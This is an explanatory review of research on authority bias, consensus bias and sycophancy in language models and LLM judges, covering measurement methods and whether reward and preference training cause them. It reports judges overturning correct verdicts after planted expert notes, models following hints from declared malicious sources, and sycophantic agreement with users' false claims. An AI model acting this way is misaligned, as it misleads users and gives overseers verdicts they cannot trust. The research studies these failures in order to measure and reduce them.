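# Reward Design and Training Objectives as a Possible Cause of Systematic Evaluative Bias in Language Models

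## What evaluative bias is, and where it could come from

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge text as well as write it. Researchers and companies use them to grade answers, compare two replies to the same question, and choose replies to train another model on. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the work into four forms: scoring, answering yes or no, comparing a pair, and choosing from a list.

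Suppose a language model judge gives a student's answer to a physics question 6 out of 10. The judge then gets the same question and answer with one line added at the end, which says that a professor thinks the answer is right but gives no reasons. This time it gives the answer 8. If the gap persists across many answers and many runs, it is more than noise, and the added line is causing it.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested cases like this experimentally. They gave a model each multiple-choice question nine times, once alone and eight times with a single line in which someone endorses an answer. The endorser has one of four ranks (in medicine, from first-year student to board-certified physician) and backs either the right answer or a wrong one. The line has the same form for every rank, so a consistent difference between ranks suggests that the rank itself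 is the cause.

Evaluative bias is a repeatable shift in a model's judgement caused by a feature irrelevant to quality or truth, or by giving a relevant feature the wrong weight. One form is authority preference, where the model rates a claim or answer higher because of its source's standing or signs of expertise, such as a title or citation, by more than these are worth as evidence. Another is consensus preference, where the model gives a claim or answer more credit for being widely held or familiar than this warrants as evidence.

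Evaluative bias can also occur when expertise isn't involved. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, gave models identical statements and varied the stated author, including the author's nationality. If a model's evaluation shifted with nationality, that would be evaluative bias. Ignoring a good source is also evaluative bias, because it gives a relevant feature the wrong weight.

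Much of the literature uses the names "authority bias" and "bandwagon bias". *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates authority bias with a false decimal comparison, 3.11 > 3.8, supported by an invented book citation. Its bandwagon example is an instruction telling the judge that 90% of people believe one answer is better. A phrase like "nine out of ten dentists" combines both appeals, since it cites a majority and a profession.

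### Three meanings of consensus

Researchers use "consensus" for three different things, which need not go together.

A stated majority is a sentence in the prompt such as "most people say B" or "85% of respondents chose B." *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers such statements when it defines bandwagon bias as a tendency to prefer responses that appear to have majority support. Simply reporting a poll is milder. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on news writing, excludes survey results reported with their sample size and limits. It counts a passage as biased only if the writer uses the numbers to make dissent look unreasonable.

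Some claims and phrases are common in the text a model learned from, so the model predicts them easily. Typicality bias is a preference for easily predicted text over less predictable text of equal quality.

The third meaning is the majority view among the labellers of the training data, which is harder to spot because it doesn't appear in the prompt. Developers train models on judgements from people or other models that compare pairs of answers. If most of these labellers share a belief or a taste, answers that fit it win more often. The model can learn this pattern even if nobody outside the group agrees.

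A stated majority, familiar wording and labellers' own views can all favour the same claim. Take the old claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains. A prompt can state that most people believe it, the sentence is a stock phrase, and labellers who believe it will mark down an answer that denies it. The three can also occur separately. A prompt can cite an invented poll in support of a claim that nobody has ever written down, and a few dozen labellers can share a preference for bulleted answers that the wider public lacks. The place to look for the source of a bias towards familiar wording is the pretraining text, and for a bias towards labellers' views it is the preference data. A bias towards stated majorities could have come from either.

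### When deference is right

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether the listener should believe it depends partly on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, explains more generally that a reliable person's assertion is itself evidence for what they assert. So a judge does not make a mistake merely by giving the professor's assertion some weight.

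How much weight to give an expert's opinion is harder to settle. Worsnip separates two meanings of "expert": someone the public treats as an authority, and someone with a track record of being right. Deferring to a good track record is sound, but checking the record takes much of the knowledge that a lay person lacks. Status is easy to see, but it is little guarantee of being right. A language model reading a prompt is in a worse position than most lay people, since the word "professor" may be its only evidence of expertise.

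The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the Marquis de Condorcet's classic 1785 argument about majorities. Suppose each voter is right more often than not, with the same probability as every other voter and independently of the others. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with 3 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

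Independence does most of the work in this argument, and it often fails. People see the same evidence and share the same assumptions, so they make the same mistakes together. Goldman works out what that does to the value of a second opinion. Let X be an expert who believes a claim H, and Y another who agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is true})}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ is false})}$$

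If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement leaves the odds as they were after X's. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time, regardless of whether X is right. Y's agreement adds something only if Y would catch some of X's errors, which makes the bottom probability smaller than the top one. The same applies to familiarity, because a claim on ten thousand web pages may have ten thousand independent authors or one author and many copies, and the count alone does not show which.

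Calibrated deference means moving towards a source's answer by exactly as much as the source's reliability warrants, which can be expressed as a change in the odds. Authority preference and consensus preference are any movement beyond that amount.

Some researchers hold judges to a stricter standard. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) say a faithful judge should decide on content alone, regardless of labels such as "expert" or "human" on the answers. Ye and colleagues likewise treat any difference between the verdicts with and without a cue as a sign of bias. This standard has some merit because the experimenters invented the cues, and a judge choosing the clearer of two explanations can simply read both, but the judge wasn't told that the cues were invented. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that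 a change of answer should be assessed by the support available at the time, since credible evidence is sometimes misleading. By that reasoning, counting every change of verdict as bias will misclassify some warranted updating.

How much weight a judge should give an expert's claim depends on what the judge can check for itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that can open a database and confirm that all 200 rows arrived after a migration. Its prompt also includes a claim that an expert has already found the work incomplete. That claim would be some evidence for a judge with no access to the database, but it adds very little once the judge has counted the rows.

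### Sycophancy and the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user even when doing so makes a response less accurate or its judgement less sound. It overlaps with authority preference, but in sycophancy the influence comes from the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compares a cue that attributes an answer to a "verified source" with one in which the user claims to be a domain expert and endorses the same answer. Both cues appeal to expertise, but training a model to disagree with its users does not directly address the influence of the verified source. Kumar and Chopra therefore call for separate tests for the two.

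The user is both the source of a claim and the audience for the reply. Trying to please the user is sycophancy in the everyday sense, while overrating the user's claim looks much more like authority preference, with the user as the authority. Shapira and colleagues think that factual sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, comes largely from giving the user's assertion too much weight. If they are right, sycophancy is less distinct from the other two preferences than the usual term "people-pleasing" suggests.

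The definition of sycophancy in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires that affirming the user displaces independent judgement, but not that the model says anything false. It excludes warmth, genuine agreement and updating on new evidence. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) is narrower. It separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, and studies them only where the model demonstrably knows the right answer under a neutral prompt. A model may also yield to pushback because it was unsure to begin with. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) sample a model's answer to the same question 50 or 100 times, and reserve "pure sycophancy" for cases where all the answers match but the model still yields.

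These distinctions affect what a study can prove about causes. Much of the evidence concerns users, and a training step that teaches a model to please its user doesn't necessarily teach it to trust professors.

### How developers train a language model

Before training, a language model has an architecture, the fixed structure of its network, but has learned nothing. Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, which includes attention, an operation that lets each position in a text use information from other positions.

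In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar.

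All training after the base model is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers, which teaches it the form of a reply.

Preference training uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer that a person or a model preferred. In the classic version, developers first train a reward model on these pairs to give any answer a single score, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Reward model training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of one answer being preferred to another depends on the difference between their scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

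Verifiable rewards replace the preference with a program's check. The program runs a unit test or compares the final answer with a key, and the model earns its reward if the check succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) summarises the methods as follows: SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and verifiable rewards teach judgement against a program. The difference matters for authority preference because a labeller comparing two answers may favour the one that quotes a professor, while a program comparing a number with a key gives no reward for the quotation.

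The order of the training stages varies between models. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model whose main versions go through SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and that one line of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning to the base model with no SFT. "Before preference training" can therefore describe models that have had quite different training.

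### Architecture, pretraining or post-training

The professor's two extra points could have come from the architecture, if it gives a line more weight because of its position in the prompt. They could also have come from pretraining. Writers of textbooks and news articles often go on to treat what a professor says as true, and a network has to learn this pattern to predict such text well. Or they could have come from post-training, if labellers preferred answers that relied on credentials and the model learned the same preference.

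Reward design is one part of post-training. It covers who labels the answer pairs and with what instructions, how the reward model turns labels into scores, what a program checks, and how hard training pushes the model towards high reward. SFT is also part of post-training, but in SFT the model copies examples and nothing scores its answers. A bias that first appears during SFT therefore comes from post-training but not from the reward.

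If researchers find the bias in a base model, before any preference training, then preference training did not create it. The cause could still be the architecture, the text that developers chose, or the objective of predicting that text. The text and the objective are both part of training design, and changing either might have produced a network with the same architecture but without the bias. A transformer with random starting weights has no information about professors, so finding the bias in a trained base model does not show that it is built into the architecture.

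*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) divides the possible origins of cognitive biases into pretraining, finetuning data and random variation between training runs. Its "pretraining" category covers the whole pretrained model, including the architecture, so it combines the effects of architecture and training text. Separating them would require training different architectures on the same text, or the same architecture on different texts.

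Guo and colleagues attribute yielding under full certainty to alignment training, and link yielding under uncertainty to gaps in the training text. They may be right, but observing a behaviour at the end of training does not show when the model acquired it. A model could have learned to yield before alignment training, from the many written conversations in which people back down.

The sources can also add up. Pretraining might give a model a mild trust in professors, roughly as much as the evidence warrants. Labellers might share that trust, and preference training might then push it well above the warranted level. In that case the stages would produce the bias together, and researchers would need to find out how much each one contributes.

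## How deference to authority and majority opinion is measured

In a paired test, the experimenter writes two prompts that are identical except for one cue, such as an endorsement, a citation or a poll result, and compares the model's responses. For example, the model might grade a physics answer, then grade the same answer with a professor's endorsement added.

### Invented references and stated majorities

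Ye and colleagues systematized the paired test in 2024 with CALM, a set of twelve bias tests for LLM judges. The authority test adds an invented book, web address or quotation to the worse of two answers, and the majority test adds a claim that most people prefer that answer. They counted how many verdicts stayed the same after these additions. They also sent unchanged prompts twice to measure how often verdicts changed without any addition.

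GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added, but it also changed 14% when the same prompt was repeated. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore subtract the share of verdicts that change on a plain repetition from the share that change with the cue, and call the result the excess. By this measure, the 2024 figures put the effect of invented citations on six judges at between 1 and 24 verdicts in every 100, and the effect of stated majorities at between 13 and 31.

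Also in 2024, Park, Jwa and colleagues published *OffsetBias*, which used debiased data to tune judges against such effects. Newer judges behave differently. Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the CALM tests in October 2026 on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They count an effect as a bias only if the entire 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 verdicts in 100. By that standard, none of the five 2026 judges is biased towards stated majorities.

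Fake citations still change judges' verdicts, but apparently because they count against the answer that contains them. Adding a citation only to the worse answer cannot reveal this, because a judge that penalizes citations then looks accurate. Lukassen and colleagues also added citations to the better answer, and in that condition they found a bias in 2026 judges. The direction of the bias is clearest in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. A fake citation on the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. This is the reverse of a preference for authority, and it may not be a mistake, since the citations were invented and some were implausible.

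Two of the typed decision models in the same study, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When a prompt claims majority support for the worse answer, Qwen changes 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while the two derived models change 26 and 27. They share Qwen's pretraining, so the difference must come from something else. Lukassen and colleagues cannot say whether the cause was the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the verdict was read out.

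Having a model write out its reasoning does not reliably protect its judgments from the influence of majority opinion. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted statements that falsely claimed the majority favored a wrong answer. On human-preference data, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell sharply, while that of DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, fell by 1 to 6 points. Reasoning models did better on factual questions. In its written reasoning, R1 often began with its own assessment, noted that it conflicted with the majority, and then changed its criteria until they supported the majority's answer.

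### Expert labels and famous institutions

A cue can also name the source of an answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers labelled as written by an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. Both models favoured the sources in that order, and their explanations did not give the labels as a reason.

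*Prestige over merit* (2025) adapts a method from hiring research, in which employers receive the same CV under different names. Language models acting as journal editors and reviewers read the same manuscripts under randomly assigned author identities. Revealing an author's identity lowered reviewers' recommendations to reject by about 25% of the average rejection rate. Institutional prestige mattered more than gender or race, and papers from low-prestige institutions received lower quality scores in every field.

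Both experiments show that labels change judges' verdicts, but not how much an expert label should change them. Without that figure, we can't distinguish a preference for authority from sensible use of the label as evidence.

### How much a source should count

For multiple-choice questions, Bayes' rule determines how far a model should shift toward a source's answer. Suppose a question has four options and a source names one of them. Let $p$ be the probability the model assigned to that option before seeing the source's answer, and $q$ the probability that the source is right on such questions. Assume that when the source is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong options.

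If the named option is correct, the source names it with probability $q$. If another option is correct, the source lands on this particular wrong one with probability $(1-q)/3$. The odds of the named option after hearing the source are therefore

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q}{(1-q)/3}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The log-odds of the named option should shift by

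$$\Delta = \ln\left(\frac{3q}{1-q}\right)$$

A source that guesses at random has $q = 0.25$ and should produce a shift of 0. A source that is right half the time should produce a shift of 1.10, and one that is right 80% of the time should produce a shift of 2.48. Below 25% the shift is negative, because a source that does worse than chance is evidence against whatever it names. With only two options, the factor of 3 becomes 1, and the shift is $\ln(q/(1-q))$.

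The starting probability $p$ does not appear in the formula, so a calibrated model shifts by the same amount in log-odds whether it was nearly certain or very uncertain at the start. The change in percentage points will still differ a lot. Solving the formula for $q$ gives $q = e^{\Delta}/(3+e^{\Delta})$, the accuracy that would justify a measured shift of $\Delta$.

The derivation assumes that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. An expert who learned from the same flawed textbook as the model therefore adds less evidence than the formula implies, for the reason Goldman gives about disciples.

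### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured these shifts directly in three small open reasoning models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B). They tested each model on 800 questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. To each question they added a line saying that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thinks the answer is a particular option, chosen regardless of whether it was right. They ran every version 500 times (200 for SmolLM3) because calculating a log-odds shift requires a good estimate of how often the model picks each option.

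A given source shifted the log-odds of the option it named by nearly the same average amount wherever the model's starting probability for that option was between 10% and 90%. The ratios between the probabilities of the other three options also stayed roughly the same. This pattern matches Bayes' rule, so in form the models respond to a hint much as a calibrated reader would.

The professor shifted Qwen by 3.86 on average and Gemma by 3.42. The dog shifted them by 2.40 and 2.08, and the friend shifted them about as much as the dog did. By the formula, Qwen's shifts would be appropriate if the professor were right 94% of the time and the dog 79% of the time. If Qwen would otherwise choose an option in 10% of runs, the professor's support raises that to about 84% and the dog's raises it to 55%.

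A suggestion from a dog produces around 60% of the effect of one from a professor, so only the remainder depends on the professor's standing. A test with only a professor would combine the two effects. When the dog's suggestion moves a model strongly on a question, the friend's usually does too (the correlations run from 0.78 to 0.89), and responses to two of the sources help predict the response to the third. Guo and colleagues describe the shift as the sum of the source's strength and a susceptibility specific to the question and the suggested option.

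They then stated the source's accuracy in the prompt. For 200 questions per model, they described the source as a predictor that is correct with a given probability and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random, each equally likely. This matches the formula's assumptions, so the warranted shift is known.

| Stated accuracy | Warranted shift | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
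| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 4.31 | 1.95 |

Qwen and Gemma react far more to the presence of a suggestion than to its stated reliability. Both move towards an option even when the prompt says the predictor that named it is never right. As the predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the warranted shift rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rises by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Gemma gives too much weight to unreliable predictors and too little to reliable ones. Qwen's shift is almost exactly right at 95%, but mostly because it shifts a lot at every accuracy level.

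The models can also move away from an answer when the prompt makes that easy. When the prompt said a professor thought a given option was *not* the answer, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still shifted both models toward the hinted answer by about 0.44. When the hint appeared in a passage from an external website, a warning not to rely on it reduced the shift by between 1 and 2 but did not eliminate it.

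### Could reward training produce this pattern?

Guo and colleagues tested one possible cause on a tiny transformer trained from scratch on 800 artificial questions. In the first phase, the network learned to treat two sources correctly. The correct shift was 0 for the weak source, which carried no information, and 1 for the strong source, which was right about 47.5% of the time. In the second phase, the network received a reward of 1 whenever it chose the hinted answer, whichever source the hint came from, and a penalty for moving away from its behaviour at the end of the first phase.

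In theory, this reward adds a constant to the log-odds of the hinted answer. The constant is the reward divided by the penalty weight, here 1/0.6, or about 1.67. After training, the network followed the weak source to a substantial degree, even though that source still carried no information. It followed the strong source more, so it kept the ranking of the sources but gave the weak one too much weight, much as the language models do with the professor and the dog.

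The final response has three parts, which Guo and colleagues write as

$$\Delta = A + B - C$$

$A$ is the response to the hint before reward training. $B$ is what the training adds to the log-odds of the hinted answer when the hint is present, and $C$ is what it adds when there is no hint. $C$ can be large even though every question in the second phase had a hint, because both kinds of prompt use the same network weights. In the simpler version of the experiment, this drift accounted for much of why some questions were more susceptible than others to both sources.

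The experiment shows that a reward for following hints is enough to create the pattern, but not that such a reward created it in Qwen or Gemma. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no checkpoints from which to measure $A$ and $B$ in those models. They also chose when to stop the artificial training partly because its curves resembled those of the language models, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. A large $A$, already present after pretraining, could produce the same final shift even if the reward contributed little.

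### Expertise ladders

Mammen and colleagues tested 11 open models on mathematics, law and medicine, using endorsers of four ranks. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1 (a version with 8 billion parameters), which answered 54% of questions from the medical exam set MedQA correctly with no endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, 3 points when a third-year student did, 9 when a chief resident did, and 36 when a board-certified physician did. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident.

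Endorsements of the correct answer also raised accuracy more when the endorser was more senior. The physician's endorsement added 38 points and the chief resident's added 12. The results table shows that the first-year student's endorsement lowered accuracy by 13 points, but the paper's text describes this change as near zero. If the table is right, the model was less likely to choose the correct answer when a first-year student endorsed it than when nobody did.

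Two features of the method limit what the ladder shows. Mammen and colleagues read the answer from the model's probabilities for the option letters, before it wrote anything. Their finding that reasoning models are as susceptible as others therefore applies to those models only when they answer without reasoning first. Some baselines are also very low. Phi-4 scored 27% on MedQA, and Qwen 2.5 14B gained 18 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Deference would have lowered its score, so the gain suggests that the added line also changed how well the letter probabilities reflected the model's knowledge.

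Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested authority and consensus in one experiment. Their prompts said that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes/no question. When the prompt attributed the wrong answer to nine experts, four models followed it 36.5% of the time on BoolQ, a set of reading questions, compared with 16% when it was attributed to nine language models. On ethics questions, the figures were 64% and 39%. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

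These percentages include mistakes that the models would have made anyway. With no group in the prompt, they got 10 to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong, so a group of nine language models had only a small effect there, while a group of nine experts had a large one. In a second experiment, an expert and a language model disagreed. The models being tested seldom changed their original answer, but when they did on BoolQ, they moved to the expert's side 91% of the time. When the expert was replaced by a friend, they moved to the friend's side 40% of the time.

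Not every study finds such a gradient. Guo and colleagues contrast the results of Mammen and colleagues with those of *When Truth Is Overridden*, a 2026 paper by Keyu Wang and others in which expertise made little difference.

### Groups of agents

In all these tests an experimenter invents the majority, but another method lets a majority form within a group of AI agents, which are models acting on their own. Each agent sees what the others have chosen and then chooses again. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reported on research of this kind by Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*. The *Science Advances* paper appears to be the published form of a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024).

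In the preprint, agents choose between two options when no information favours either. It measures how strongly they move to the more popular option, which it calls the "majority force". This force depends on how capable the model is and how large the group is. Above a critical size, which differs between models, the group no longer reaches agreement. Groups of the most capable models can agree at sizes well beyond the 150 to 250 members that *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, gives as typical for informal human groups.

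This is conformity but not consensus preference. When neither option is better, agents lose nothing by joining the majority, and doing so lets them coordinate. A test for bias needs a majority that is wrong and agents that have some way of knowing it. Dolan mentions two follow-up preprints that come closer to such a test. In both, the same mechanism leads agents to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

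### When following the source is reasonable

One objection to the expertise ladders is that physicians are right more often than first-year students. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rises 38 points when a physician endorses the right answer and falls 36 when a physician endorses a wrong one, so the endorsements raise its overall accuracy if physicians are right on more than about 48% of the questions. Mammen and colleagues made half of the endorsements wrong, presumably a higher error rate than real physicians would have. Their ladder shows that rank has an effect, but a calibrated model would also defer more to higher-ranked endorsers.

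The same goes for Bajaj and Tiganj's study. Their groups were right half the time, so following them didn't help on average, but the models weren't told this. In Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj measured a log-odds shift of 7.97 towards the answer of nine experts who were wrong. If the experts judged independently, that shift is appropriate for people who are each right 71% of the time, which is a modest view of expertise. It would only be appropriate for nine experts repeating a single opinion if the source of that opinion were right 99.97% of the time. The model is told only that the experts were asked the same question, so either interpretation is possible.

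Guo and colleagues answer the objection most directly by stating the source's accuracy in the prompt, which determines how far the model should shift its answer. No view of expertise makes it reasonable to move towards a predictor that is right 0% of the time. The main weakness of this evidence is that the models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle the stated percentages better.

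Another approach is to let judges check the work themselves. Brown and colleagues gave judges tools to inspect finished computer tasks, along with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. They took the majority verdict of three runs, both with and without the note, and used automatic checks to determine which verdicts were correct. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

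In 75% of these reversals by Claude Opus 4.7, and 67% by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge investigated as before, stated the right conclusion and then gave the opposite verdict, even though the expert's opinion could add little by that point. Notes attributed to a domain expert had the largest effect, and notes attributed to an earlier LLM judge had the smallest. A note that named a source without asserting anything had no more effect than filler text of the same length, so added text alone does not explain the reversals.

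The note also led Sonnet 4.6 to correct 30% of its verdicts on tasks it had judged wrongly, where the note was right. Across the study, about a third of such corrections came from a check that the judge had previously skipped. An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%. A useful test therefore has to measure resistance to bad advice and openness to good advice separately.

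The paired test also does not exclude the possibility that a model goes along with a suggestion because it reads the line as an instruction, without forming any view of the source. Guo and colleagues found this in some of the written reasoning about the malicious actor, and it would help explain why a dog does so well as a source. Psychologists similarly distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where people conform to fit in. Bajaj and Tiganj doubt that normative influence applies to models, which have no embarrassment to avoid, while *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) argues that it does. Training could teach a model to comply with a suggestion without teaching it to overrate experts, and a shift in log-odds looks the same in both cases.

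## How preference labels come to favour authority, agreement and the familiar

A preference label records one person's choice between two answers, usually made within a few minutes. Often that person can't check every statement in both answers and has to judge by whatever is easy to see. If the person could check everything, the label would mostly reflect the quality of the answers.

Preference datasets differ in who labels them and what instructions the labellers receive. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three. For HH-RLHF, made by the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote between replies from different models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

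For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and £0.30 to give a pair overall scores. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that the error check took less than three minutes and the scores less than a minute and a half. The instructions told the error checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but gave no such advice to the workers giving overall scores. Those workers could use any criteria they thought important, and had to imagine how happy they would be with each answer as a user. Most preference labels come from this looser kind of judgement.

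Suppose two answers disagree about whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. In eighty seconds a worker can see which answer sounds confident, uses technical terms or gives references, but finding out which one is right may take much longer. The worker is much like Goldman's listener, who has to judge a mathematical claim by who is making it, except that the worker can judge the source's expertise only from the writing.

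### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence directly. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about style. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then marked the factual errors. The researchers marked a subset of 300 answers themselves, more carefully, to estimate the true error rate. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

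| Style instruction | Found by crowdworkers | Found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the answers that had the most. The researchers' figures rest on only about 60 answers per style, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% could not be. Hosking and colleagues also acted as their own experts, which is a weakness, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

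Even an error that a worker notices may lower an answer's score only slightly. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error reduced the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request reduced it the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Assertiveness was correlated with higher scores (0.68), though people may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

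A confident manner hid errors in this experiment, but there is little sign that expert vocabulary did. When the hidden instruction asked for long words and technical terms, "as if you are an expert", crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.4% of answers, compared with 5.1% of answers in simple language. That difference is not significant, and the researchers also found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers.

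### Agreement with the user

The best-known analysis of what preference labels reward is also from 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from those comparisons:

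$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if reply A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if reply B does and $0$ if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's fitted weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so these few features predict the labels nearly as well as a large network does.

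Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone was an even better predictor. The effects are modest, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points with the others held equal. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies. The labels therefore reward both agreement and truth, and the regression alone doesn't show what happens when a rater has to choose between them.

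Sharma and colleagues tested this separately with 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user states the misconception, one reply corrects it and explains why it is wrong, and another argues for it as persuasively as a language model can. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of replies without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

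The crowdworkers in this test were judging replies to other people's mistaken beliefs, so the agreeable reply was not flattering them. They couldn't always tell a good argument for a true claim from a good argument for a false one. The misconceptions were also popular, such as the claim that people use ten per cent of their brains, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with a widespread belief. Sharma and colleagues present the result as evidence on sycophancy, but a preference for familiar claims could have produced some of the same choices.

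Agreeing with the user is often correct, so a label that rewards agreement may be a good one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to separate agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones by having a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. When the two replies in a pair differed in agreement, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but not by much. In HH-RLHF, it was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

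Much of that advantage came from claims where agreeing was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. One plausible reason for the difference is that Chatbot Arena voters are often judging replies to their own opinions, while paid annotators are less invested. The prompts and competing models also differ, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

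Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn to provide it. That seems right about the labels, but the training that follows could still produce a bias toward agreement. They also raise the possibility that a reward model trained on many examples where agreement with a valid claim is preferred could learn to favour agreement in general.

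### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Human and machine preferences start to diverge when a reward model is trained on the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features common in text from language models: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. There were 100 such pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

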